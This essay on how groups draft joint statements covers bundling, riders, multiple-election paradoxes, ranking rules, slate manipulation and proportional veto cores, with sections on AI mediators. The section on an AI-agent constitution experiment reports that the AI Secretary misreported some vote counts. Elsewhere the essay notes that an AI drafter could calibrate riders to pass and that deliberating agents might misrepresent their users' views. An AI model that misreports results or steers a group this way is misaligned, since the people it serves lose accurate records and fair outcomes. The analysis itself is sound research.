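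The figure also depends on what the convener counts. If 60 of 100 participants vote and 48 say yes, support is 80% of voters but 48% of participants. People who "somewhat" accept a text on a rating scale may not vote for it in a ballot, and an AI mediator can report predicted support that nobody has expressed. A convener who picks among these measures after seeing the results can nearly always find one that clears 60% or two thirds. The convener can prevent this by announcing the threshold and the counting method before drafting starts, and afterwards publishing how many people voted yes, voted no and did not vote.

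## Packages and clause-by-clause votes

If a ten-clause statement has 80% support, that figure doesn't show how many members support each clause. Clauses put to a single vote form a package, and combining them this way is called bundling.

Bundling often comes from a logroll, in which each member votes for clauses she dislikes so that the others will vote for hers. The law dictionary quoted in *Ohio's One-Subject Rule* defines logrolling as combining matters that might each fail alone, so that the minorities behind them add up to a majority. A rider is an unpopular clause that somebody attaches to a popular text without giving the other members anything in return. They accept it because they want the rest. Gilbert, in *Single Subject Rules and the Legislative Process*, complains that most legal scholars treat riders as a kind of logrolling. A logroll leaves a majority better off, though it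 may badly hurt a minority, whereas a rider leaves a majority worse off than the same text without it.

A group can break up a package through division of the question, in which a member asks for a separate vote on part of the text. In a line-item vote, every clause automatically gets its own vote. Neither procedure lets members write new text, which requires a substantive amendment.

### Three clauses and a rider

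Suppose three members are writing a statement, and each wants a different clause in it. Each member gains 3 if her own clause is adopted and loses 1 for each of the other two that is adopted. The table compares several texts with having no statement.

| Text | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clause A alone | +3 | −1 | −1 | Fails, 1–2 |
| Clause B alone | −1 | +3 | −1 | Fails, 1–2 |
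| Clause C alone | −1 | −1 | +3 | Fails, 1–2 |
| A, B and C | +1 | +1 | +1 | Passes, 3–0 |
| A, B, C and a rider that costs everyone 0.9 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | Passes, 3–0 |
| A and B | +2 | +2 | −2 | Passes, 2–1 |
| A, B and a rider that costs everyone 1.9 | +0.1 | +0.1 | −3.9 | Passes, 2–1 |

If this group voted clause by clause, every clause would fail, but the whole package makes every member better off. The drafter can add a clause that no member wants, wiping out nearly all of that gain, and still win unanimously, because each member only checks that the package is better than nothing, as Oregon's voters did under a closure threat.

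The drafter does better still if it needs only two votes. It can leave out member 3's clause, which raises the gain of the other two, and then attach a rider that imposes twice the loss. An AI mediator that could estimate how much each member valued each clause could work out how large a loss a rider could impose and still pass.

Trades between members can also do harm without a drafter. If each member lost 2 instead of 1 from each other member's clause, members 1 and 2 could still gain 1 each by passing A and B together, but member 3 would lose 4.

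If members could vote to strike clauses, they would remove the rider by three votes to none. But they could also undo the trade. From the package of A, B and C, members 1 and 2 would vote to strike C, and members 1 and 3 would then vote to strike B. Clause A alone would lose by two votes to one. The group would end up with no statement, although all three members preferred the original package. If members 1 and 2 looked ahead, they would stop after striking C, and member 3 would lose 2 from an agreement that was supposed to benefit her.

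### When every clause passes and nobody wants the result

If the gains and losses are reversed, separate votes can pass clauses that every member would reject as a package. Suppose each member gains 1 from two of the clauses and loses 3 from the third, a different one for each member. Every clause then passes by two votes to one, but each member ends up worse off by 1, so the package would have failed unanimously. A drafter who wants all three clauses adopted should bundle them in the first example and split them in this one. Whoever chooses between one vote and several can therefore influence the result, so the drafter should not make that choice.

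Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998), in *The paradox of multiple elections*, studied a related problem that can arise without any assumptions about gains and losses. Suppose three people vote yes-yes-no, yes-no-yes and no-yes-yes on three proposals. All three pass, though nobody voted for all three. With 13 voters and three proposals, the winning combination can be the only one of the eight possible combinations that no voter chose. In an example with 11 voters and four proposals, each proposal passes by six votes to five, yet the most common ballot, cast by three voters, is a no to all four. Scarsini (1998), in *A strong paradox of multiple elections*, proved that every combination sufficiently close to the winning one can also receive no votes.

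Brams and colleagues found that none of the roughly 1.8 million people in Los Angeles County who voted on 28 statewide propositions in November 1990 voted for the county's winning combination on all 28. That is not very surprising, since there are about 268 million possible combinations of yes and no votes. Their result on three environmental bond issues from the same ballot is more telling. Fewer than 6% of voters chose the winning combination of yes, no, yes, while about 26% voted for all three and 25% against all three.

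Such a result need not be bad. In the three-voter case, each voter gets her way on two of the three proposals and may be quite content if she cares equally about all of them. Brams and colleagues claim only that the winning combination is nobody's first choice. That outcome does harm when members lose heavily on the clauses that go against them, as in the reversed example, or when the value of one clause depends on another.

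### Clauses that depend on one another

A member's preferences are separable if her view of each clause stays the same whatever happens to the others, and linked if it doesn't. A diner may prefer red wine with meat and white with fish, so asking her to choose the wine first makes little sense. Golenbiewski, Hodge and Moats (2011), in *Cost-conscious voters in referendum elections*, show with a mathematical model that concern about cost can also link preferences. A voter may support either of two spending proposals alone but not both together.

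*Sequential composition of voting rules in multi-issue domains* (Lang and Xia, 2009) gives an example in which five people decide whether to build a swimming pool and a tennis court.

| Voters | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Pool only | Court only | Neither | Both |
| 3 and 4 | Court only | Pool only | Neither | Both |
| 5 | Both | Pool only | Court only | Neither |

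If they vote on both at the same time, and each votes for what is in her favourite outcome, the pool and the court both pass by three votes to two, and four of the five get their worst outcome. People tend to vote in this hopeful way. In *Voting behavior in one-shot and iterative multiple referenda*, Grandi, Lang and colleagues ran laboratory votes on two linked issues and found that participants were more often optimistic than pessimistic about the issue they were not voting on. Repeating the vote until the result settled sometimes left the group better off.

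Dean Lacy and Emerson Niou had shown more generally in *A problem with referendums* (2000) that when voters' preferences on different issues are linked, separate majority votes can miss a combination that would beat every other. The votes can even select a combination that loses to every other, or one that every voter likes least. They found that these two outcomes are ruled out if voters can trade votes, or if the issues are voted on one after another and each result is announced before the next vote.

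In the example, if the town votes on the pool first, the pool passes, and the voters then reject the court by four votes to one. If it votes on the court first, it builds only the court. Voting in sequence therefore avoids the worst outcome, but whoever sets the order chooses what the town gets.

Voting on clauses in sequence also gives less protection as the number of clauses grows. Lang and Xia describe a vote on three issues in which all three proposals pass, the first with only one vote against it, although every voter would have preferred any outcome without the first proposal. The voters who approved it had each hoped for a combination that later votes ruled out. Lang and Xia recommend deciding first the issues on which others depend, such as the main course before the wine, but this works only if one order suits everybody. Conitzer and Xia, in *Paradoxes of Multiple Elections*, find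 that sequential voting can still select a combination that does badly under common ranking methods, even when no member's preference on one issue depends on the result of another. It performs much better when all members rank the issues in the same order of importance and each cares more about an earlier issue than about all the later ones together, because it then always selects the combination that would beat every other.

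In real sequences of votes, people can also fail to see what they give up by approving an early proposal. Garrett and McCubbins describe how voters in Austin, Texas, faced many narrowly targeted bond measures in the 1980s and 1990s, one at a time and with no chance to compare them all. Where total taxes or debt are capped, local governments have a reason to hold their votes before others use up the room. A two-page limit on a statement could likewise give supporters of each clause a reason to seek an early vote.

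### Reasons that contradict the conclusion

Group statements usually give reasons for what they recommend, and the two are logically linked. Suppose three members agree that the council should install lights in a park if and only if the park is unsafe at night and lighting would make it safer.

| | The park is unsafe at night | Lighting would make it safer | The council should install lights |
|---|---|---|---|
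| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Even when each member's views are consistent, a clause-by-clause vote can produce a statement that accepts two reasons but rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

Somebody has to resolve the contradiction before the group can publish. A drafter who treats the votes on the reasons as binding will recommend lights, while one who treats the vote on the recommendation as binding will advise against them and struggle to explain why, because members 2 and 3 reject the lights for different reasons. An AI mediator that turns clause votes into coherent prose has to make the same choice, perhaps without anybody noticing. The convener can prevent this by announcing beforehand which votes will count.

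A higher threshold also removes the contradiction. If more than two thirds of a group accept each of two reasons, more than one third must accept both and therefore the recommendation, so fewer than two thirds can reject it. The group may still fail to adopt the recommendation, but it can't formally reject it. The threshold has to be three quarters with three reasons and *k*/(*k* + 1) with *k* reasons, so a statement with many reasons needs near unanimity.

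### Single-subject rules

Gilbert counts 43 American states whose constitutions restrict bundling through some version of the single-subject rule, which requires each law to deal with one subject. The rule is meant to stop logrolls and riders and to let the public see what a law contains.

The weakness of the single-subject rule is that nobody can define a subject. A California judge remarked that almost any two measures share one if it is described abstractly enough. In 2004 a Louisiana court struck down a constitutional amendment that 78% of voters had just approved, because it banned both same-sex marriage and civil unions. The court said that two separate amendments would have been valid. A higher court reversed the decision because it found that the amendment had only one subject.

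Courts have rejected most challenges under the rule, according to *The Single Subject Rule*, though they have found more violations in recent decades. Gilbert's *Does Law Matter?* (2011) used surveys to estimate how many subjects ballot propositions contained. A judge was 78 percentage points more likely to find a violation in the proposition with the highest count than in the one with the lowest. Judges' ideology also mattered, particularly on politically prominent propositions and where the law was unclear. The Volokh Conspiracy's *What's Next for the Single Subject Rule?* (2011), a post by Richard Hasen and John Matsusaka, reports that judges' politics has more influence as courts enforce the rule more aggressively, perhaps more than in any previous research of this kind. So the text does constrain judges when it plainly covers many subjects, and their politics matters more when it doesn't.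 This evidence doesn't show how many riders the rule keeps out.

Even a neutral judge would often get the three-member example wrong. If clauses A, B and C concern parks, schools and buses, the rule forbids the package that benefits everyone. If the rider also concerns parks, the rule allows it to be attached to clause A.

Gilbert proposes a better test, in which a judge would ask whether each part of the law would win a majority in a separate vote if all the legislators kept their promises to one another. Clauses A, B and C would pass because the members have agreed to support one another's clauses, but the rider would fail. Gilbert admits that judges would have to guess at legislators' preferences.

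The test relies on promises, however, and participants who each send an opinion to an AI mediator make none. If the mediator assembles the package, clause A would fail the test just as the rider does. A convener could fix this by requiring the drafter to list, for each clause, the members who want it and what they accept in return. Members could then confirm the trade, and a clause with no entry would be easy to spot.

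### Letting participants choose what to separate

A convener can let participants choose the packages instead of defining subjects, but it is hard to decide how many of them should have to ask for a separate vote. If any one member can demand one, member 1 will demand votes on B and C, both will fail, and the trade will collapse. If striking a clause takes more than two thirds of the votes, the three members can remove the rider 3–0 but not C, which only two of them would vote to remove. The package of A, B and C survives, and everybody gains 1.

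That threshold fits this example because each clause benefits a third of the group. If 100 people trade ten clauses that each benefit ten of them, 90 have a reason to strike any one clause, and the threshold can't separate those clauses from a rider that benefits ten people in the room who are friends of outsiders. A more promising rule lets members who have made a trade ask for a joint vote on their clauses, while every other clause gets its own vote. A, B and C then pass together and the rider fails alone. Members 1 and 2 could still tie A to B and leave out member 3, so a group that worries about this should also require more than a simple majority for joint clauses.

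Any procedure that splits a text needs a final vote on the clauses that pass. In the reversed example, every clause passes but the full text leaves each member worse off by 1, so members reject it three to none in a final vote. A final vote also lets opponents use a killer amendment, striking a clause that some supporters need in order to back the rest.

A final vote may also reject a bad combination without finding a good one. If the five voters approve the pool and the court separately and then vote on having both, they reject it by four votes to one and build nothing, although all five would rather have only the pool. If they compared the four combinations directly, they would choose the pool alone, because it beats each of the others.

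Brams and colleagues favour letting voters in legislatures and referendums approve as many combinations of clauses as they like, or rank them. But the number of combinations doubles with every clause. There are eight with three clauses, which is about the most that Brams and colleagues expect a voter to rank comfortably, and 1,024 with ten. Somebody must shorten a list that long, and could leave out the combination that would have won. A convener can keep the list short without much discretion by holding separate votes on unlinked clauses and offering full combinations only for the two or three that participants regard as linked.

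### AI agents that vote on every point

In *Can AI agents make law?*, AI debaters wrote for an imaginary community of AI agents. They voted on every clause of the Secretary's draft and gave reasons for their votes. The 40 sessions took place in April 2026 and used six families of language models. In each session, a single model played all the parts, including the Secretary, which also counted the votes. The debaters cast 3,447 votes on 627 clauses.

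Few votes went against the text. Agents playing a Pragmatist or a Communitarian voted no 1.9% of the time, and those playing a Libertarian 14.9%. Half the sessions also included a "Hegemon", who argued for authoritarian rule and was the only character outside the usual range of opinion. It voted no 25.4% of the time overall, but the rate ranged from 0% to 94% depending on the model. With two of the models, it voted for everything, and its opening proposals were already as cooperative as the others'. A lone opponent could not defeat a clause under majority rule, and the drafts had the same mix of themes with or without a Hegemon.

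The Secretary's drafting mattered more. Of the clauses the researchers could trace to an opening proposal, 36% came from the agent playing a digital-rights expert, compared with about 15% for each of the other regular debaters. The only apparent reason was that its file came first alphabetically, so its proposals were at the top of the Secretary's list in every session. Voting on each point could not correct this, because the agents could reject clauses but not restore ones the Secretary had left out. The Secretary also misreported some votes, so the researchers had to recover them from the agents' own records.

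The experiment shows that software can cheaply collect a reasoned vote on every point, and that the record reveals where the disagreements lie. It also shows that a supposedly neutral drafter can favour whoever speaks first, which a convener could test for with human participants by shuffling the order of their contributions. It is poor evidence of how people would vote on clauses, because people have something to lose and they bargain. Agents that share one model may agree because of their common training, and some could not even keep up an assigned disagreement. The protocol also ended once the votes were counted. The researchers analysed the texts as the Secretary had drafted them, and the agents never voted on the whole text that survived the clause votes, so the experiment can't show whether those votes would have produced a coherent constitution.

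### Where one clause ends

Under clause-by-clause voting, whoever divides the text into clauses can still create a package by putting several provisions in one clause. Suppose one sentence gives every member a benefit of 2 and a rider gives each a loss of 1.9. As separate clauses, the sentence passes and the rider fails. If the drafter joins them into one clause, it passes unanimously because each member gains 0.1 overall. A school board does much the same when it puts classrooms and an athletics track into a single bond question. The drafter can also split a proposal that every member would reject as a whole into steps that each win a majority.

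People who try to sort clauses honestly also disagree. Two of the researchers in the constitution experiment independently assigned 100 clauses to 11 themes and agreed on 64 clauses. A rule requiring the Secretary to put only one theme in each article would still have left it plenty of discretion over which clauses to group together.

Parliamentary practice offers a partial check, since a chair normally divides a motion only if each part would still make sense if the others failed. That test catches a rider joined to an unrelated sentence, but it can also separate clauses that members see as linked. "Build a pool" and "charge for entry" each make sense alone, yet a member may want the pool only if its users pay for it. Only the participants know which clauses they see as linked, so before the vote the convener can show them the proposed divisions and ask whether their vote on one part would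 change if another part failed. Parts that many of them link should stay together, and any participant who thinks a clause contains two decisions should be able to ask for a split under the group's agreed rule for separating clauses.

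## Choosing among several candidate drafts

A group that does not want to go through a text part by part can compare several complete versions instead. One drafter may write all of them, or rival drafters may each submit one. Participants see a similar list either way, but a drafter who writes every version can have almost as much power as one who offers a single text.

### One drafter's slate and a rival's text

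With the reversion at 20, the drafter at 90 can get the five members to ratify 80. Suppose the convener asks for three candidates and the drafter submits 70, 80 and 85. The text at 70 beats each of the others by four votes to one, then beats the reversion by three to two. The group adopts 70, which is 20 points from the median. The members did better than 80 only because the drafter included 70. If it had submitted 80, 85 and 90, they would have adopted 80.

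If a rival enters a text at 40, it beats each of the drafter's texts by three votes to two and the reversion by four to one. The group adopts 40, which is half as far from the median as 70.

The rival doesn't have to be a moderate. Any text between 30 and 70 beats the drafter's slate, so a rival who wants 10 could win with 31. If the drafter expects this, it will move closer to 50, and the rival will have to do the same. But competition has this effect only when the two drafters want to move the text in opposite directions. If the other drafter prefers 85, both would rather have 80 than anything lower, so the second drafter makes the slate longer without changing the result.

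### Counting the rankings

Organisations that let people rank candidate drafts often count the rankings by the Schulze method, as the Habermas Machine does. *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (2026) proves that a draft that beats every other in pairwise votes is always the method's only winner, so the method's extra steps matter only when every draft loses to some other.

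Schulze (2018), in *The Schulze Method of Voting*, gives an example with 21 voters and four options.

| Voters | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | A | C | D | B |
| 2 | B | A | D | C |
| 4 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | B | A | C |
| 3 | D | C | B | A |

Every option loses at least one head-to-head vote. D beats B by 19 votes to 2, C beats B by 15 to 6, A beats C by 14 to 7, B beats A by 13 to 8, C beats D by 12 to 9, and D beats A by 11 to 10.

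The method therefore also counts indirect victories. A path is a chain of victories from one option to another, and its strength is the number of votes for the weakest victory in the chain. D loses to C directly, but D beats B with 19 votes, B beats A with 13, and A beats C with 14, which makes a path of strength 13 from D to C. The strongest path from C to D is the direct one, with 12 votes, so D ranks above C.

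| Rival | Strongest path from D to the rival | Strongest path from the rival to D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 13, through B | 12, through C |
| B | 19, direct | 12, through A and C |
| C | 13, through B and A | 12, direct |

D wins because it has the stronger path against each rival. A, with eight first choices, would have won if only first choices were counted, even though 13 of the 21 voters prefer B to A.

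### Why the slate matters more than the ranking rule

An older rule elects the option whose worst defeat is smallest. According to Schulze, it agreed with his method in almost 99% of randomly simulated cases. In the five-member group, the text nearest the median participant always beats every other, so any two rules that elect such a text when one exists will elect the same one. With 70, 80 and 85 on the slate, 70 also wins if the convener counts only first choices or awards points by rank. Switching among these rules leaves the result unchanged, whereas the rival's entry moves it by 30 points.

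The voting rule does matter if the drafter can add extra texts to the slate. Suppose each member gives a text one point for every text they rank below it.

| Texts on the ballot | Points for 40 | Points for 70 | Winner on points | Schulze winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 70 | 3 | 2 | 40 | 40 |
| 40, 70, 80 | 6 | 6 | tie | 40 |
| 40, 70, 80, 85 | 9 | 10 | 70 | 40 |

The texts at 80 and 85 have no chance of winning, but they increase the number of texts that the text at 70 can finish above. If only first choices count, the drafter can use the reverse trick. If the drafter submits only the text at 70 on its own side and adds texts at 22 and 35, the members at 20, 35 and 50 split three ways, and 70 wins with two votes out of five.

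Voting theorists call options clones if every voter ranks them next to one another. The texts at 70, 80 and 85 are clones here, because no member ranks the text at 40 between them. Under the Schulze method, adding or removing clones cannot change whether one of them wins. *Single-Winner Voting with Alliances* (2024) describes it as one of very few methods that have this property and also never penalise an option for moving up on somebody's ballot. Ranked Pairs is the only other well-established one it names. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) sets a stricter test of whether people can see for themselves that clones have no effect. Ranked Pairs passes, but the Schulze method fails, partly because its count has no natural rounds for people to follow. A convener who uses the Schulze method should probably explain that submitting copies gains nothing, or participants may submit them anyway.

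A voting rule that protects against clones doesn't ensure that the candidate drafts differ in substance. A drafter who submits sixteen versions of a text at 70 has in effect entered one candidate, though participants who have read all sixteen may feel that they had plenty of choice. Ballots are better evidence of variety than wording, since texts with no sentence in common can mean the same thing. If everybody ranks the drafter's candidates together, with neither the reversion nor a rival's text between them, the drafter has offered variations on one position.

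### "None of these"

A slate can give the drafter more power than a yes-or-no vote if participants cannot reject every text on it. Suppose the five members rank texts at 90, 92 and 95, and the convener publishes the winner. The drafter gets its favourite, 90, although three members would rather keep the reversion at 20. In a ratification vote, the drafter could not have passed anything above 80.

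The ballot therefore needs a "none of these" option, which should state what happens if it wins. If the option reads "none of these, and last year's statement stays in force", and last year's statement was at 40, the option competes just as the rival's text did and beats the text at 70. If it reads only "none of these", some members will take it to mean silence and others a new round of drafting, so their rankings won't be comparable. The Debian software project, which adopted the Schulze method in 2003, puts a default option on its ballots and drops any proposal that fails to beat it.

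A convener can also hold two votes, as New Zealand did when it chose among new flag designs and then compared the winner with the existing flag. Two votes allow a version of the killer amendment. Suppose the drafts are at 50 and 75 and the reversion is 30. The members at 20 and 35 can help 75 win the first vote, knowing that it will lose the second. If the reversion is on the same ballot as the drafts, they can try the same tactic by ranking 30 first, 75 second and 50 last. Under the Schulze method this produces a tie between 30 and 75, so they might end up with 75, the text they like least.

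### Menus from a drafter who is unsure

*Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020) shows that a drafter can benefit from offering a menu, such as 60 and 80, even if 80 alone could pass. In its model, a proposer faces one voter, who can pick any option on the menu or keep the status quo, and the proposer does not know which position the voter prefers. The model also fits a group that decides by majority votes between pairs of options, if the options lie on one line, because the group then picks whatever the median participant would.

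Suppose the reversion is 20 and the drafter at 90 thinks there is a 60% chance that the voter is at 35 and a 40% chance she is at 55. At 35 she accepts texts up to 50, and at 55 up to 90.

| Drafter offers | Result if she is at 35 | Result if she is at 55 | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 90 | 20, because she rejects it | 90 | 48 |
| 50 and 59 | 50 | 59 | 53.6 |

Offering both 50 and 59 gives the drafter the best average outcome. The voter at 55 chooses 59 because it is slightly closer to her position, and the voter at 35 will still accept 50. The drafter includes the lower text only to avoid a rejection.

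Kartik and colleagues work out which menu is best for the proposer under each kind of uncertainty. If voters close to the status quo are more likely than voters close to the proposer, the best menu contains every option between the status quo and the proposer's favourite. This is because removing a stretch of options from the middle would push more voters down to the bottom of the gap than up to the top. With the full menu, a voter whose position lies between the status quo and the proposer's favourite gets exactly what she wants, which takes away most of the proposer's power.

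The other cases are easiest to describe for a proposer who cares only about the average result. If voters' views are more likely to be close to the proposer's, it should offer only its favourite. If intermediate views are the most likely, the best menu usually runs from some minimum up to the favourite. If they are the least likely, the best menu contains the proposer's favourite and options near the status quo, but nothing in the middle. A drafter who faces a polarised group may therefore omit the compromise that a convener would want included.

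A longer menu also doesn't necessarily show more goodwill from the drafter. Proposers offer more options when they are more averse to risk, and fewer when they expect the voter to agree with them, because they worry less about a veto. In examples where the voter's position follows a bell curve, the menu shrinks as the proposer becomes more certain of that position. If the status quo is at 0, the proposer's favourite at 100 and the voter's expected position at 45, the lowest option on the menu rises to 90 as the uncertainty disappears. Romer and Rosenthal's fully informed drafter would offer the same text. An AI drafter that predicts votes well thus has little reason of its own to offer a real choice.

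Under fairly general conditions, the best menu that runs from a minimum up to the proposer's favourite leaves no voter worse off than a single proposal would, and makes some better off. A menu is therefore worth asking for, but offering one doesn't show that the proposer is neutral.

### Final-offer arbitration

In final-offer arbitration of pay disputes, each side submits one complete offer and a neutral arbitrator must choose one of them without changing it. American states have used the procedure for police and firefighters, and Major League Baseball uses it for players' salaries. An arbitrator who can write a compromise tends to settle between the two demands, which gives both sides a reason to exaggerate. The economist Carl Stevens argued in 1966 that having to choose one offer would remove that reason, because the less reasonable offer would lose.

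Whether the offers meet depends on how well the two sides can predict the arbitrator. Suppose one side wants a low figure and the other a high one, each cares about the average result, and the arbitrator picks the offer nearer to her own view of what is fair. Both sides think her view is equally likely to be anywhere between 40 and 60. If the low side offers 40, the high side can offer 60, win half the time and get 50 on average. An offer of 55 would win more often but average only 49.4, and an offer of 70 would average 47.5. The same reasoning applies to the low side, so the offers stay at 40 and 60. Steven Brams and Samuel Merrill proved in 1983 that, for many patterns of uncertainty, the offers stay apart instead of converging on the median of the arbitrator's likely views.

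The same reasoning applies to two drafters on opposite sides who are unsure of the median participant's position. The table compares them with the single drafter at 90 who faces a reversion of 20.

| Median participant's position lies between | Single drafter writes | Two opposed drafters write |
|---|---|---|
| 40 and 60 | 60 | 40 and 60 |
| 45 and 55 | 70 | 45 and 55 |
| 49 and 51 | 78 | 49 and 51 |
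| exactly 50 | 80 | 50 and 50 |

When drafters predict votes poorly, having a rival makes little difference. As their predictions improve, a single drafter's text moves away from the median voter's position, while opposing drafters' texts move towards it. AI tools that forecast votes would therefore help a group if both sides had them, and harm it if only one drafter could submit a text.

Evidence from real disputes is consistent with the two sides' offers converging only partly. When Orley Ashenfelter and David Bloom studied police pay disputes in New Jersey in the 1980s, they found that unions won about two thirds of the final-offer cases. Two equally cautious sides who predict the arbitrator equally well should each win about half. The unions had probably made more moderate offers, perhaps because they feared losing more than employers did. Cases that reach an arbitrator are also a biased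 sample, because sides whose offers meet have nothing left to arbitrate. But a laboratory comparison that Ashenfelter and others published in 1992 found that final-offer arbitration produced at least as many disputes as ordinary arbitration, so forcing the arbitrator to choose one offer did not make the sides more likely to settle beforehand.

Unlike the voters in a group, an arbitrator has no stake in the result. But arbitration does show that competing texts can stay far apart when each drafter has only a rough idea of what the arbitrator wants.

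### Who writes the slate in AI-mediated processes

In the Habermas Machine's sessions, participants vote by ranking candidate statements, but a generative model writes every candidate. The machine's designers give 32 as an example of how many it might write, and the machine predicts participants' votes to choose the few they see. Participants can criticise the first winner, but the procedure that Tessler and colleagues describe does not let them enter their own text or reject both the first winner and the revised one. A convener could add a step for this, and could also put one or two of the discarded candidates, drawn at random, on the participants' ballot. If a discarded text won, that would suggest the predictions were off.

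*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* also has a single mediator do all the drafting. The participants are AI agents that represent Swiss lawmakers, based on the lawmakers' speeches, votes and documents from 2003 to 2023. After each draft of the joint statement, the agents judge how well it represents their views. Language models tend to choose the middle of a numerical scale, so each agent writes its judgment as a sentence, which software converts into a rating from 1 to 5 by comparing it with five reference sentences. The agents also report what the draft gets right, leaves out and distorts, and the mediator uses these reports to write the next one. The agents can influence the drafting, but they cannot submit a rival draft.

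On *Habermolt*, a public platform where AI agents deliberate for their users, an agent that thinks an important position is missing can add its own candidate statement. Every agent then ranks all the candidates, so no single drafter controls which statements are considered. The platform's designers worry, however, that an agent trying to win with its statement may express its user's view less faithfully.

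Another difficulty is timing. When somebody adds a statement, the platform puts it in the middle of each existing ranking until the agents return and update their rankings. Suppose agents for the five members have ranked 70, 80 and 85, and one agent then adds 40. Three of the five members prefer 40, but with 40 in second place on every ballot, 70 still beats it by four votes to one until enough agents revise their rankings. The person who started the deliberation can close it at any time, and closing it before then would shut out the new text.

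Opening the slate to many authors may not make it varied either. The platform's designers measured how similar the agents' opinions were within each deliberation, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745, and those that followed an interview with the user about the topic averaged 0.649. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. These figures are for opinions, not candidate statements, and only 33 opinions came from interviews. But agents that write similar opinions will probably write similar candidates, so the convener can't count on one of them to supply the missing text at 40.

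### Slates that represent the whole group

Generative social choice, an approach that Sara Fish and colleagues developed, treats every statement that anyone could write as a candidate. Because nobody can vote on an infinite list, a language model predicts how strongly a given participant would support a given statement, and searches for the statement that the most people in a given set would support. The output is a set of statements that each represent part of the group and may contradict one another.

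Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, add a limit on the slate's total length. Their procedure starts at the highest level of support and uses the model to generate a statement that as many participants as possible would support that strongly. A statement joins the slate if it has enough supporters for its length. With ten participants and a limit of 100 words, for example, each person accounts for ten words, so a 30-word statement needs three supporters. The procedure then sets those supporters aside and repeats the search with the remaining participants, lowering the required level of support when no more statements qualify.

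If the model answers every question correctly, every group that is large enough and agrees closely enough to deserve a statement gets one. Each opinion must also get space in proportion to its support, so if nine of ten participants hold one opinion and the tenth holds the opposite, the majority's view must fill nine tenths of the slate. Boehmer and colleagues call a slate that gave the two opinions equal space "highly misleading". They also prove weaker guarantees for models that make mistakes. In tests on drug reviews and an online deliberation, their system did better than four simpler methods on satisfaction and proportionality. An earlier pilot with hundreds of participants produced five statements on how chatbots should adapt to their users.

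The language model still controls which candidates exist. The guarantee covers unwritten statements only as far as the model's search can find them, and if the model never generates a popular position, its supporters can be left with a poor substitute. The proportional veto core, a stricter standard, lets any large enough part of the group object to a text in favour of one that nobody has offered. Participants don't rank anything themselves, so a convener would need to ask them whether the statement the system assigns to them represents their view.

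A proportional slate describes a divided group well, but it may be a poor set of options for a vote. Suppose the procedure gives the five members two statements, one at 28 for the members at 20 and 35, and one at 65 for the rest. If the convener then asks them to choose a single position, 65 wins by three votes to two, and the group ends up 15 points from its median because no statement on the ballot lies between 28 and 65. Before that vote, the convener should add the reversion to the ballot and give participants time to propose their own compromises.

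## Guarantees that count texts nobody offered

Ranking rules compare only the texts submitted to a vote. When the drafter at 90 submits 70, 80 and 85, every ranking rule picks 70, even though 50 would have beaten it. A different kind of rule compares a text with every text that could have been written, including those the drafter left out.

### The proportional veto core

The idea comes from Moulin (1981), in *The proportional veto principle*. In the words of Kondratev and Ianovski, in *Veto Core Consistent Preference Aggregation*, *x*% of the voters should be able to block roughly *x*% of the outcomes. The exact definition, which Ianovski and Kondratev (2020), in *Computing the proportional veto core*, set out, gives a coalition *T* of |*T*| members, in a group of *n* members with *m* texts, this many vetoes:

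*v*(*T*) = ⌈*m*|*T*|/*n*⌉ − 1

The brackets mean rounding up. The coalition blocks a text if its members all prefer the same *m* − *v*(*T*) other texts to it, because they could then veto everything else and be sure of a text they all like better. The proportional veto core is the set of texts that no coalition blocks. Moulin proved that it always contains at least one text.

With five members and ten texts, the numbers are as follows.

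| Members in the coalition | Vetoes | Texts they must all prefer to the one they block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 7 | 3 |
| 5 | 9 | 1 |

One member can therefore block only the text she ranks last. Suppose the ten texts are at 4, 14, 24 and so on up to 94. The member at 20 ranks 94 last and can block it alone. She and the member at 35 both rank 74 and 84 below the seven texts from 4 through 64, so together they can block 74 and 84. The members at 65 and 80 can block 14 and 24 in the same way, and either can block 4 alone. The core is 34, 44, 54 and 64.

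The core depends on which texts count. If only the drafter's texts at 70, 80 and 85 count, the core is 70. If every position from 0 to 100 counts equally, the core runs from 35 to 65, which excludes 70. The members at 20 and 35 are 40% of the group, so they can block a text if they both prefer more than 60% of all texts to it. They can block 70 because they both prefer every text below it, which is 70% of all texts.

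The core can differ from the majority's choice. In an example from Ianovski and Kondratev, 60 people rank three options *a*, *b*, *c* and 40 rank them *b*, *c*, *a*. A majority vote picks *a*, but the 40 can block it, which leaves *b*. They suggest that *a* may be right for a president and *b* for a meeting time, since most people could attend at *b* but the hall would be half empty at *a*. Choosing a group statement that claims to express common ground seems more like choosing a meeting time.

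The core can also be large. With random rankings, many voters and a few options, it contains half the options on average. In the five-member group, a drafter at 90 who may choose any text in the core will choose 65, which is still 15 points from the median.

Members can reach a single text by taking turns striking the one they like least. In Dennis Mueller's 1978 version, each member proposes a text, the status quo joins the list, and the text left at the end wins. If the five members propose their own positions and the status quo is 0, the result is 65 when they strike in order from the member at 20 to the member at 80, and 35 when they strike in the reverse order. Under Ianovski and Kondratev's "veto by consumption", the result doesn't depend on order, because all members wear down their lowest-ranked remaining texts simultaneously and at the same speed until one text is left.

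### Sampling from an endless list

Nobody can list every statement a group might make. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, therefore replace the list with a sampler, such as a language model with a fixed prompt, and measure a set of texts by how often the sampler would produce one of them. They also allow a margin of error, ε. A coalition *T* blocks a text if the texts that all its members prefer to it make up a share greater than

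1 − |*T*|/*n* + ε.

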